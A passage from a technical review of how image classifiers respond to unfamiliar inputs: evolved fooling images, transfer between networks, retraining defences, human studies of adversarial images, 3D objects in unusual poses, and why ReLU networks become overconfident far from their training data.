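High confidence transferred much less often than the label did. Only 6.1% of the images got the same label with at least 99% confidence from both copies of the same design. When the labels matched, the network used in the search was more confident in 96.6% of cases. The search seems to find features that several networks have learned from the same photographs, then add details that work on only one network.

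Changes that follow a network's gradients seem to transfer worse between networks. Robinson and Graham altered photographs so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, yet GoogLeNet gave them any label the researchers chose. Those labels did not carry over between GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and cropping or mirroring the picture restored the original label. Nguyen and colleagues averaged over crops and mirror images during their search, which probably excluded such fragile effects.

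Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered photographs until they became coloured noise, while keeping ResNet-152's label unchanged. VGG-16 gave the same label to 10% of the less heavily altered images and to none of the most heavily altered ones. Some of the 10% may be due to remaining traces of the original object.

Nguyen and colleagues also searched for images that raised the average confidence of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a near-copy of AlexNet. After 4,000 generations, 231 labels had an image with an average of at least 90%, which means that all three networks gave it at least 70%. Across all labels, the median average was 65.2%. Two networks at 98% and a third near zero would produce the same figure, so for many labels the images may have fooled only AlexNet and CaffeNet.

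### Adding a class for fooling images

A network might learn to reject fooling images if they have a style of their own. Nguyen and colleagues added a 1,001st class to ImageNet, filled it with 9,000 evolved images (about seven times the size of an ordinary class) and trained a new network on all 1,001 classes. They then repeated the CPPN search against this network, and the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. Training this way did not prevent fooling unless the added class was oversized.

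The same approach failed on MNIST. The researchers trained 15 networks in sequence, adding the newest fooling images to the training set each time, until these made up about a quarter of it. The last network still labeled new fooling images with a median confidence of 99.15%. The researchers suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits, which are also simple strokes on a plain background.

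A further test supports this explanation. The researchers gave the retrained ImageNet network 70 recognisable Picbreeder images, and it put 45 of them in the new class, although it had not been trained on any CPPN images of recognisable objects. It had apparently learned to detect the look of CPPN images, whether or not they show anything recognisable. The fall to 11.7% is therefore weak evidence that the network became more cautious about unfamiliar images in general.

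Gupta and colleagues had much less success with retraining. The table compares median confidence before and after they added a class of about 10,000 fooling images.

| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPPN, before | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| CPPN, after | 83.97% | 60.05% | 75.42% |
| Pixels (extended), before | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| Pixels (extended), after | 99.72% | 2.60% | 99.95% |

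Only ResNet-50 with pixel noise improved greatly, and SPOOF still reached a median above 97% on all three networks when given three times as many attempts. But Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer, so the new class relied on features that the network had learned from photographs. Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole network for ten days, which allowed it to learn features specific to CPPN images. The newer result shows that retraining only the last layer doesn't work, but it is still unknown whether full retraining would protect a ResNet-50 or a vision transformer.

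### One image for many captions

CLIP and similar models have no fixed list of labels. CLIP turns the image and a caption into lists of numbers and measures how well they match by the cosine of the angle between them. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, searched for one image that matches many captions at once, by maximising the lowest of its scores:

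$$\max_{\mathbf{x}}\ \min_{k}\ s(\mathbf{x}, c_k)$$

where $s$ is the cosine and $c_1, c_2, \dots$ are the captions. They used the titles of ten famous paintings together with the painters' names. The real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles, and an image of random noise scored between 0.12 and 0.18. The best fooling image, which looks like nothing in particular, scored at least 0.54 with all ten. In an image search it would come up ahead of the *Mona Lisa* for "Mona Lisa" and ahead of *Guernica* for "Guernica".

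An ImageNet classifier can't assign high probabilities to several labels for the same image, because its softmax probabilities sum to 1 and only one label can exceed 50%. CLIP scores each caption separately, so one image can get high, nearly equal scores for ten captions. If a softmax turned those scores into probabilities, none would be close to 1, and the image would look like an uncertain case. Whether it counts as a confident error depends on how a system uses the scores.

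*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Picbreeder with a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in place of human visitors. The model chose which images to breed from and publish, with no target label. When the researchers gave it written descriptions of up to 1,000 different personalities to adopt, fine-grained patterns with no recognisable content filled 10–20% of the archive. The researchers liken these patterns to adversarial images, but this is so far a guess. They suggest having the model caption each pattern repeatedly to check whether its descriptions stay consistent.

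### Can people guess the label?

Nguyen and colleagues had not systematically tested the assumption that fooling images are meaningless to people. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 48 of the CPPN images to about 200 people. They told participants that a machine had labelled each image and asked them to choose between its label and one taken at random from the other 47 images. Participants chose the machine's label 74% of the time (chance is 50%) and did better than chance on 45 of the 48 images.

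In further experiments, people chose between AlexNet's top two labels or among all 48 labels, and most did better than chance in both cases. Results were similar whether the researchers asked them to guess the machine's answer or to say what the picture was. In another test, people saw eight of the evolved static images together and picked the one that best matched a label such as "robin", and 81% of them did better than chance.

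Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that the share of people above chance is a misleading measure. With 48 images and 48 labels, a participant who matches the machine on only two images counts as agreeing with it. They calculate that about 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with the machine by this measure. In the 48-label experiments, the average participant matched AlexNet on about 10% of the images, well above the 2% expected by chance, but none of the 335 participants matched it on half of them. The label that people chose most often differed from AlexNet's for at least three quarters of the images.

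Their own first experiment tested whether the choice of wrong answers affects how often people agree with the network. They showed people ten of the 48 images, each with four labels to choose from. In one version, the three wrong labels were drawn at random from the other images. In the other, the researchers picked wrong labels for things that look somewhat like the image. For example, the alternatives for a glowing orange curve that AlexNet labels "volcano" were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% with similar ones, where chance is 25%.

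The experiments are easier to compare after correcting for chance, as Cohen's kappa does. If $p$ is the observed agreement and $c$ is the agreement expected by chance, the corrected figure is $k = (p - c)/(1 - c)$. This is the share of images whose label people would have to know to reach agreement $p$ if they guessed at random on the rest.

| Labels on offer | Agreement | Chance | $k$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
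| AlexNet's and one random label | 74.2% | 50% | 0.48 |
| AlexNet's and three random labels | 49.8% | 25% | 0.33 |
| AlexNet's first and second choices | 61.6% | 50% | 0.23 |
| All 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% | 0.08 |
| AlexNet's and three similar labels | 28.5% | 25% | 0.05 |

The value of $k$ falls from 0.48 to 0.05 across the rows, whereas it would stay about the same if people recognised the object. This suggests that people see something orange and curved, rule out the labels that don't fit, and guess among the rest. Ruling out labels helps a lot when the alternative is one random label, but hardly at all when there are three similar ones.

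How well people can match images to the network's labels depends as much on the choice of images as on the choice of answers. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five images for each label, and Dujmović and colleagues asked people which of the five looked most and least like the object. Other participants then matched the most similar images to their labels far more often than chance and the least similar less often than chance, although AlexNet was equally confident about both. The researchers also used a standard gradient method to make their own images resembling television static for AlexNet and ResNet-18, and people matched none of them to its label more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone had noticed that the evolved static often contains a small "object" near the centre, which may be why people could sometimes match those images to their labels.

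One objection is that Dujmović and colleagues picked the competing labels by eye, and so chose those most likely to tempt a person. The comparison with AlexNet is also slightly unfair, because the search had optimised the images for AlexNet. GoogLeNet, for which they weren't optimised, gave the same label as AlexNet to only 17.3% of them. Low agreement between people and AlexNet therefore doesn't show on its own that people see in a fundamentally different way from networks. To address this, Dujmović and colleagues collected 20 images that at least nine of ten different networks confidently gave the same label. When offered similar alternatives, people still chose that label slightly less often than chance.

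The two groups disagree more about what would count as recognition than about the data. Zhou and Firestone accept that their participants probably didn't recognise most of the images. They compare the task to seeing that a cloud looks like a dog without taking it for one. A classifier has to choose a label, and its output can't distinguish looking like a dog from being one. On this view, "bagel" is a sensible label for a golden ring, and the fault is the 99% confidence. This is plausible for the CPPN images with typical colours and parts, but it doesn't work for the gradient-made static, in which people found nothing.

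In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) use images that people can classify. They argue that unrecognisable images are a less direct test, because a classifier learns to tell the classes apart but not to tell them from things that aren't objects. They took four recent ImageNet networks trained to resist small malicious changes to an image, and used an image generator to search for pictures that two of the networks labelled differently. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The other participants' majority choice predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time, while each network predicted it between 48.6% and 51.3%.

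The four networks' figures look worse than they are because they were bound to average about 50%. Whenever two networks give opposite answers to a two-way question, exactly one of them matches the person. The informative result is that none of the four did clearly better than the others. In a fairer comparison, 17 other networks that played no part in making the images matched people's answers 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time.

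## Rendered 3D objects in familiar and unfamiliar poses

Unlike most evolved patterns, a rendered object usually has a correct label, so researchers can count a classifier's errors. Alcorn and colleagues did this to measure how much recognition depends on an object's pose (its position and orientation). They placed one 3D model at a time against a plain background, changed only its pose, and recorded Inception-v3's labels.

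### Thirty objects in ordinary views

Twenty of the 30 3D objects are vehicles, and the other ten include a traffic light, a park bench, an umbrella and a German shepherd. Six numbers set an object's pose. Three give its position (left or right, up or down, near or far) and three give its rotation. Yaw turns the object about its vertical axis, like a car on a turntable. Pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll tips it sideways.

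As a control, the researchers rendered every object upright from 36 ordinary views, using twelve yaw angles at each of three distances. Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of these images correctly, with an average confidence of 0.78. This is higher than its 77.45% accuracy on ImageNet photographs, so its errors on unusual poses can't be due to the rendering alone.

The control result is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the 3D models partly for how well Inception-v3 recognised them. The control also used a white background, while the main experiment used grey. In a separate check, the researchers paired renders of 17 other objects with real photographs in the same pose, and Inception-v3 gave both images the same label in 71.43% of the 56 pairs. They placed each render on the background from its photograph, which may explain some of the agreement.

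### Ninety million random poses

The researchers then sampled a million random poses for each object under each of three lighting levels, for a total of 90 million images. They chose each rotation angle uniformly from the full circle and let the centre of the object fall anywhere in the frame. Accuracy ranged from 0.29% for the jeep to 49.88% for the umbrella, with a median of 3.09% and a mean of about 7% across the 30 objects.

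A second test measured how easily a correct label changes. For each object, the researchers took 100 random poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly, then tried 100 new random values for one of the six numbers while keeping the other five fixed.

| Number changed | New values that gave a wrong label | Typical smallest change that did so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left–right position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
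| Up–down position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% change in the object's area |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

The last column shows that a turn of 8 to 10 degrees can change a correct label, but not that it usually does. Of 100 random pitch angles, four or five will lie within 8° of the starting angle, and in the typical case all of these kept the correct label. The starting poses also came from the random sample, so many were already unusual, and Inception-v3 may have labelled some of them correctly by only a narrow margin.

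### What the 3.09% measures

Uniform sampling makes ordinary poses rare. The share of samples in which pitch and roll are both within 30° of upright is

$$2 \times \left(\frac{60}{360}\right)^2 \approx 5.6\%$$

The factor of 2 is there because a half turn in both pitch and roll leaves the object upright but facing the other way. A classifier that recognised every roughly upright object and no others would therefore score only 5.6%.

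Many samples also cut off part of the object. An object half as wide and half as tall as the frame is completely visible only if its centre falls in the middle half of the frame in both directions, which happens in 25% of samples. Moving the object further away reduces the cropping but leaves fewer pixels to recognise it by, and most of Inception-v3's correct labels were for objects near the camera.

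Some poses are ambiguous even when the whole object is in view. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) separates uncommon viewpoints from accidental ones, which hide the object's structure, as when a painting is seen from its edge. People would fail on many accidental views too. Alcorn and colleagues did not ask people to label the random poses, so we don't know how accurate a good observer would be. They also call labelling an arbitrary pose "ill-posed".

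The scoring is also strict, so a minivan labelled "minibus" counts as an error, just as one labelled "safety pin" does. All eight objects with an accuracy below 1% are cars, vans or trucks, for which ImageNet has several similar labels.

Two other results suggest that the low accuracy isn't only due to cropping and distance. The researchers repeated the random sampling with three soccer balls, a volleyball and a ping-pong ball. Inception-v3 mislabelled the soccer balls only 4%, 4% and 5% of the time. A soccer ball shows much the same pattern from every side, and even a fragment includes the black and white corners, so turning or cropping it hides little of what identifies it. The error rate was 47% for the volleyball and 48% for the ping-pong ball, although many of the wrong labels, such as "golf ball", were reasonable. The researchers also mapped the labels of 15 four-wheeled vehicles, keeping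 them centred and fairly close to the camera while changing only pitch and roll. Inception-v3 mislabelled all 15 in 83% of the poses.

The 3.09% figure is therefore good evidence that recognising a vehicle depends on its orientation, but it is a poor estimate of how often a classifier would fail on objects that a person could name.

### Which wrong labels appeared

Across the 30 objects, 990 of the 1,000 labels appeared at least once, and 132 appeared for every object. There were still 797 different labels among the wrong answers with a confidence above 0.7, with a median of 240 per object. A label was counted if it appeared even once among the three million images of an object, so the counts show that changing the pose alone can produce many different labels, but not how evenly the labels are spread. The researchers did not report response entropy, which would measure this.

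Most of the wrong labels had low confidence. For a typical object, the median confidence was 0.41 when the label was right and 0.21 when it was wrong. Nearly all ordinary photographs passed a confidence threshold of 0.38 on the networks that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested. The same threshold would reject more than half of the wrong labels on these renders, but also a large share of the correct ones. Wrong labels with a confidence of 0.9 or higher would still pass, and every object had at least 1,350 of them.

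Changing the lighting altered only some of the common labels. The researchers listed the 50 most frequent labels for each object under bright, medium and dark lighting, and divided the number of labels on all three lists by the number on at least one. The median was 47.10%, which means that between 29 and 36 of the 50 labels on each list were common to all three. The pose and the object therefore have a strong influence on the label whatever the brightness.

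The median gap in accuracy between an object's best and worst lighting was 2.29 percentage points. That is small in absolute terms but large next to a median accuracy of 3.09%, so the effect of lighting is harder to dismiss than the researchers suggest.

For a few labels, such as "safety pin", the misleading poses of different objects look alike, which suggests that one arrangement of lines produces the label. For most labels the poses look quite different, so the label alone isn't enough to identify the feature responsible.

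Alcorn and colleagues also searched for poses that would produce a chosen wrong label, using the 50 most common wrong labels for each object as targets. A search using estimated gradients reached the target in 92% of attempts, but with a median confidence of only 41%. The patterns that Nguyen and colleagues evolved for AlexNet had a median confidence of 88.11%. The two searches differ in many ways, including that a pose search can adjust only six numbers and can't change the object itself.

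### Do other networks fail on the same poses?

For each object, the researchers took 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a confidence of at least 0.9, and tested whether the errors transferred to other networks. AlexNet mislabelled 99.9% of these poses and ResNet-50 99.4%. AlexNet also mislabels 99.67% of random poses, so selecting poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled made almost no difference to AlexNet's error rate. Its result is therefore little evidence of a weakness common to all three networks.

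AlexNet's wrong labels matched Inception-v3's 10.1% of the time, and ResNet-50's matched 27.7% of the time. If two networks spread their labels evenly over 240 classes, they would agree by chance on about 0.4% of images. Real labels are less evenly spread, so chance agreement is higher, though probably well below 27.7%. Some odd poses seem to contain features that ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 have both learned to associate with the same wrong label. On most poses, the networks all fail to recognise the object but give different labels, because each relies on different features. Networks of different design agreed at a similar rate on evolved patterns, at 17% to 21%.

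The researchers also tried YOLOv3, a network that finds and labels objects in a scene, on the 13 objects it had been trained to detect. It was right on 24.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled and on 81.03% of a sample that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly with high confidence. The second figure provides a baseline, which the AlexNet test lacks, so this is better evidence that the same poses are hard for different networks. Results varied greatly between objects. Among the poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled, YOLOv3 recognised 0.3% of the school buses but almost 70% of the jeans, for which the correct answer was "person".

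### Training on unusual poses

Alcorn and colleagues suggest two causes for the errors, and both could contribute. ImageNet's photographs mostly show objects in common poses, and the networks may fail when an object departs even slightly from those poses. As evidence for the first cause, the researchers compared some of the misclassified renders with all of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the same class. Even the most similar photographs mostly showed the object in a different pose.

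However, a gap in the training data can't be the whole explanation. *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021) trained networks on renders with camera positions and lighting sampled uniformly from a fixed range, then tested them on renders from the same range. Both convolutional networks and transformers still made many errors.

Alcorn and colleagues next trained AlexNet on misleading poses. They added 30 classes to ImageNet, one for each object, and filled each with 1,300 renders that Inception-v3 had confidently mislabelled. The median error fell from 99.67% to 6.7% on new random poses of the 30 objects, but only from 99.81% to 89.2% on seven other 3D models from the same classes. AlexNet had apparently learned to recognise one particular school bus in any pose, but this helped little with a different school bus.

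Even the 6.7% may have little to do with shape. The researchers note that AlexNet could have used the grey background to tell renders from photographs, and would then have needed only a distinctive colour or surface to tell the 30 objects apart. The network that Nguyen and colleagues trained with an extra class for fooling images seems to have used a similar shortcut, since it also rejected recognisable CPPN pictures.

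Later work used more objects. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), Ruan, Dong and colleagues alternated between finding a varied set of viewpoints that mislead a classifier and training the classifier on them. They report that this made several classifiers considerably more robust to changes of viewpoint. The resulting test set, described in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), has 100,000 misleading views of 1,000 synthetic objects.

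### Turning one axis at a time

Accuracy is much higher when the object stays whole and at a sensible size. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, rendered 17 objects and rotated each about one axis at a time, against two backgrounds that suited the object and one plain grey one. They chose objects that ResNet-50 labelled correctly more than 90% of the time when nearly upright. Across 38 networks, accuracy averaged 29.5 percentage points lower in unusual poses than in upright ones. The smallest drop was 14.5 points, for an EfficientNet trained on about 300 million images, and the largest was 45.5.

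All the networks did worst when the object had turned by about 90°. Beyond that, many objects look more familiar again, because an upside-down or back-to-front object often has nearly the same outline as an upright one.

Turning the objects about all three axes at once lowered accuracy by a further 6 to 16.5 points, and changing their size as well lowered it much more. The combined result came close to a simple product:

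$$P(\text{right, turned and resized}) \approx P(\text{right, turned}) \times P(\text{right, resized})$$

Moderate weaknesses can combine to produce accuracy as low as Alcorn's. Suppose a hypothetical network is right on 50% of rotated objects and 40% of resized ones. If the effects are independent, it should be right on about 20% of objects that are both rotated and resized. If cropping left only a quarter of those recognisable, accuracy would fall to 5%.

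Some of the wrong labels have an obvious visual explanation. The best network labelled a cannon "harp" or "guillotine" at 90°, a tank "shield", and a mountain bike "unicycle" in many poses. When a hammerhead shark's head was out of sight, the network labelled it as another kind of shark, as a person would. The researchers selected these examples by eye, so the examples don't show how often wrong labels are this understandable.

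When an object turned in the plane of the picture, the weaker networks did better if the background stayed upright, probably because it helped them recognize the object, but the best networks did better if the background turned too. Only the best networks improved when the researchers replaced the scene with plain grey. An upright scene behind a tilted object seems to have interfered with recognition in these networks.

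Unusual poses also cause errors in photographs. Alcorn and colleagues filmed a real phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from strange angles and found frames that Inception-v3 mislabelled with high confidence. To see how common the problem is, Abbas and Deny used about 10,000 images from videos that people filmed while walking around everyday objects. The 38 networks were on average only 5.2 points less accurate on these than on ordinary photographs of the same classes. Someone walking around a chair films it from all sides but never upside down, so everyday filming leaves out many of the hardest poses.

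### Surfaces, backgrounds and the contents of a mug

Rendering can also test which parts of a scene a label depends on. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built a tool for this and used it to test ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. They covered eight objects, such as a teapot and a banana, with seven animal skins. On images ResNet-18 had labelled correctly with the original surface, accuracy fell by 90% to 95%, and the new labels usually matched the skin more closely than the object.

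Here the texture covered only the object, which answers one of Burgert and colleagues' objections to the earlier cue-conflict images, where the texture also covered the background. But a leopard skin changes an object's colour as well as its texture, so the test doesn't separate the two.

Leclerc and colleagues noticed that ResNet-18 was less accurate on a rendered coffee mug when the inside of the mug was visible. Since mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain coffee, they suspected that the empty interior was the cause, and rendered the mug with different mixtures of coffee, water and milk. The label stayed the same regardless of the liquid in only 20.7% of viewpoints. "Coffee mug" was most likely with coffee, while water shifted the labels towards "bucket" and milk towards "cup" or "pill bottle". However, ResNet-18 had labelled this mug correctly in only 13.4% of plain, easy views,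 so its labels may have been unusually easy to change.

The researchers also placed the mug in 408 scenes. ResNet-18 recognized it most accurately against skies, fields and mountains and least accurately indoors and in cities, even though mugs are normally found there. Clutter explains this better than context, because accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose. When the mug was in front of a pond, the second most common label was "birdhouse", though the scene contained no birdhouse.

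To check whether results on renders hold for photographs, the researchers recreated some scenes with real objects in a real room. Half were scenes ResNet-18 had labelled correctly when rendered, and half were scenes it had labelled incorrectly. Its result on the photograph, right or wrong, matched its result on the render 85% of the time. With an even split, chance agreement is 50%, so Cohen's kappa is 0.70.

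Two sets of images made with Unreal Engine, a program for building video games, vary more factors in more realistic scenes. *PUG* (2023) has 88,328 images of objects from 151 ImageNet classes and varies one factor at a time. ResNet50 scored 81.5% on photographs. On the renders, it scored 38.0% when only the object's yaw changed, 23.6% for pitch and 22.9% for roll. All eleven networks tested scored highest on yaw, then pitch, then roll. The gap between 81.5% and 38.0% can't all be due to yaw, because Inception-v3 was right on 83% of Alcorn's renders across a full circle of yaw angles. The comparison lacks a baseline of objects in their usual pose, size and lighting, so the effect of each factor is hard to separate from the difficulty of the renders.

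Gutbier (2025) included such a baseline in the bachelor's thesis *Design and Implementation of an Unreal Engine 5 Plugin*. Its 86,016 images cover every combination of eight scenes, seven classes with four models each, six surfaces, four light colours, eight camera positions and the presence or absence of fog. ConvNeXt-Large, the best of eight networks, correctly labelled 70.5% of the images showing objects from the front with ordinary surfaces, white light and no fog, but only 37.5% of all images. ResNet-50 fell from 36.6% to 13.1%, and the low first figure suggests that some of the free 3D models were hard to recognise even in easy conditions.

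The table shows ConvNeXt-Large's best and worst results for each factor, averaged over all the others.

| Factor | Best | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera position | front, 61% | right side, 27% |
| Surface | original, 49% | checkerboard, 25% |
| Background | sand dunes, 42% | slate quarry, 32% |
| Light colour | white, 40% | blue, 35% |
| Fog | with fog, 40% | without fog, 36% |

Fog probably helps because it hides the background more than the object, which is consistent with the effect of clutter on the mug. Each percentage comes from thousands of images but only 28 3D models, so a different set of models could change how some factors rank.

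Results for lighting differ between studies. It was the hardest factor in *PUG*, with accuracies between 3.3% and 19.1%, yet Gutbier found only a small effect. *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (2022) also found networks largely robust to the colour of the light but sensitive to pose, background and size. The results probably differ because *PUG* changed the light's intensity, and a very dark image loses detail that a tinted one keeps. *The Robustness Limits* suggests that networks handle coloured light well because developers can easily imitate it during training by altering pixels, whereas turning an object requires a 3D model.

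### People and newer models

Unusual poses hardly affect people's ability to recognize objects if they have time to look. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, showed 24 people rendered objects from 51 ImageNet classes and asked them to choose between two labels. The researchers gave five vision networks the same choice by comparing their scores for the two labels and ignoring the other 998. They also gave it to several vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

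| | Upright | Rotated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

The networks' 67.1% somewhat understates their accuracy on random poses, because the researchers used an EfficientNet to choose the images, and nearly half of the rotated ones were poses that it had mislabelled. The five networks scored 80.0% on the poses that EfficientNet had labelled correctly and 54.2% on the rest. If EfficientNet fails on about 14.5% of random poses, the figure that Ollikka and colleagues quote, the five networks would average about 76% on an unselected sample, which is still far below people's 98.9%.

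The other networks' 54.2% accuracy is further evidence that different networks have learned some of the same misleading features. On those images, they chose between the correct label and EfficientNet's own wrong answer, and they preferred the wrong answer 45.8% of the time. People with unlimited time almost never did. The forced choice reveals the shared features more clearly than Alcorn's comparison of top-1 labels among 1,000 classes.

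People who saw an image for only 40 milliseconds were about as accurate as the networks, but made different errors. The networks' errors were more similar to each other's than to people's. All five networks labeled a rotated stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people labeled it correctly. People had trouble with a jellyfish whose outline looked like a lampshade, but the networks could identify it from its markings. The researchers conclude that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on detail. This agrees with the experiments on silhouettes and textures, but the evidence here comes from only a handful of images.

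Gemini 1.5 Flash nearly matched people, and the researchers could not tell whether this came from its training data or from having both labels available while it processed the image. The vision-language models in the test date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better. Recognising a turned object is a different task from judging its orientation. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) finds that current vision-language models can reliably detect that an object has turned but cannot reliably tell how far.

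Alcorn and colleagues suggested that networks would benefit from 3D information, and a recent result supports this. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) compared people and networks at picking the one image that showed a different object from the others. VGGT, a network trained on several views of each scene, scored 83.0%, and people scored 78.9%. DINOv2-Large, which processes single images and supplies VGGT's first stage, scored 28.5%. The test included abstract shapes with no name, so it measures shape perception separately from labeling.

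## Why confidence rises on some unfamiliar images and falls on others

Inception-v4 labeled random static with low confidence, while AlexNet labeled many patterns produced by evolutionary algorithms with nearly 100% confidence. Confidence was high for some rendered objects in odd poses and low for others.

As an input moves away from the training data, a classifier's confidence can rise or fall, depending on the kind of image. One group proved that it climbs towards 100% for some kinds, and another found that it tends to fall towards the level of a guess for others.

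### Why confidence can climb without limit

Many convolutional networks, including VGG and ResNet, use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Almost everything else in such a network is a weighted sum plus a constant. As long as the same units stay positive, the whole network therefore reduces to one weighted sum per label:

$$z_k = \mathbf{v}_k \cdot \mathbf{x} + a_k$$

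where $\mathbf{x}$ holds the pixel values. The weights $\mathbf{v}_k$ change when a unit switches on or off, but a network has finitely many units and so finitely many on-off patterns. These patterns divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with its own weights.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, built a theorem on this. Multiply every pixel value of an image by a growing number $t$, and the image moves outward along a straight ray from the origin. Each region is convex, which means that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so the ray can't leave a region and later return to it. With only finitely many regions to cross, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on,

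$$z_k(t\mathbf{x}) = t\,(\mathbf{v}_k \cdot \mathbf{x}) + a_k$$

Every logit now changes at a constant rate. The label whose logit has the highest rate moves further ahead of the others, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

Take a network with two labels whose logits differ by exactly $t$. The confidence is then $1/(1+e^{-t})$:

| Scale $t$ | Confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
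| 5 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.99995 |

The picture is ten times as bright at $t = 10$ as at $t = 1$, but the arrangement of its pixels is the same. Temperature scaling only delays the rise in confidence. With a temperature of 2, confidence reaches 0.993 at $t = 10$ instead of $t = 5$.

The theorem requires the network to be piecewise linear, which allows ReLU, convolutions, skip connections and the usual kinds of pooling. It also requires that no two labels have identical weights in the final region a ray enters, since their scores could then stay tied however far the ray extends. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine an ordinary trained network that breaks this second condition. The theorem holds for "almost every ray", the exceptions being the rare directions in which two labels' scores grow at exactly the same highest rate.

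Normalisation layers, which rescale features inside a network, can also affect confidence. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that batch normalisation, the kind in ResNet-50, limits the logits only for images like the training data. Layer normalisation rescales the features of each image separately, so the logits stay bounded however bright the input. Vision transformers and ConvNeXt use layer normalisation, and the theorem doesn't cover them. They can still be very confident, because the top logit's lead over the others can be large even when it is bounded.

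These newer networks also replace ReLU with GELU, a smooth variant, but that change alone probably wouldn't stop the growth. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small GELU networks without normalisation to compute $x^2$ for $x$ between −3 and 3. Far outside that range, the outputs of 14 of the 15 networks kept growing roughly linearly in both directions.

### Image files stop at white

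The guarantee requires $t$ to grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an image that already contains a white pixel leaves the scale as soon as $t$ exceeds 1. Most ImageNet networks first subtract the average colour, so their origin is a flat greyish image and moving outward along a ray raises the contrast. The contrast can rise only until the first pixel reaches black or white. After the usual normalisation, every input value lies between about −2.1 and 2.6.

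The theorem shows that confidence reaches 99% somewhere along almost every ray, but that point may lie far outside the range of pixel values an image file can store. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images.

They also tested networks trained on four sets of small images: MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers, CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They multiplied uniform noise by the smallest factor that gave the network a confidence of 99.9%, then clipped the pixels back to the legal range.

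| Training set | Median factor | Clipped images with confidence above 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The clipped images are within the permitted range, so these networks can be overconfident on valid images. The theorem doesn't explain this overconfidence, because clipping moves an image off the ray along which it was scaled. Scaling by 8.1 pushes every colour value above 0.123 past the limit, so clipping sets about 88% of the values to the maximum and turns about two thirds of the pixels pure white. A typical clipped CIFAR-10 image is white with coloured specks, and the network's confidence in it probably comes from something it learned about bright or speckled images. The experiment did not include an ImageNet network.

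### Training on noise

Since adjusting the probabilities afterwards can't remove the problem, Hein and colleagues changed the training. Half of each batch consisted of ordinary images, and the other half of blurred noise with its contrast stretched. For a noise image $\mathbf{z}$, the training loss was

$$\max_k\ \log p_k(\mathbf{z})$$

which is lowest when every label has the same probability. A stronger version, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), first searches around each noise image for the picture with the highest confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3, and then lowers the confidence on that picture. The table gives average confidence for the CIFAR-10 networks, where the lowest possible value is 0.1.

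| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise | ACET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Blurred noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise optimised for high confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

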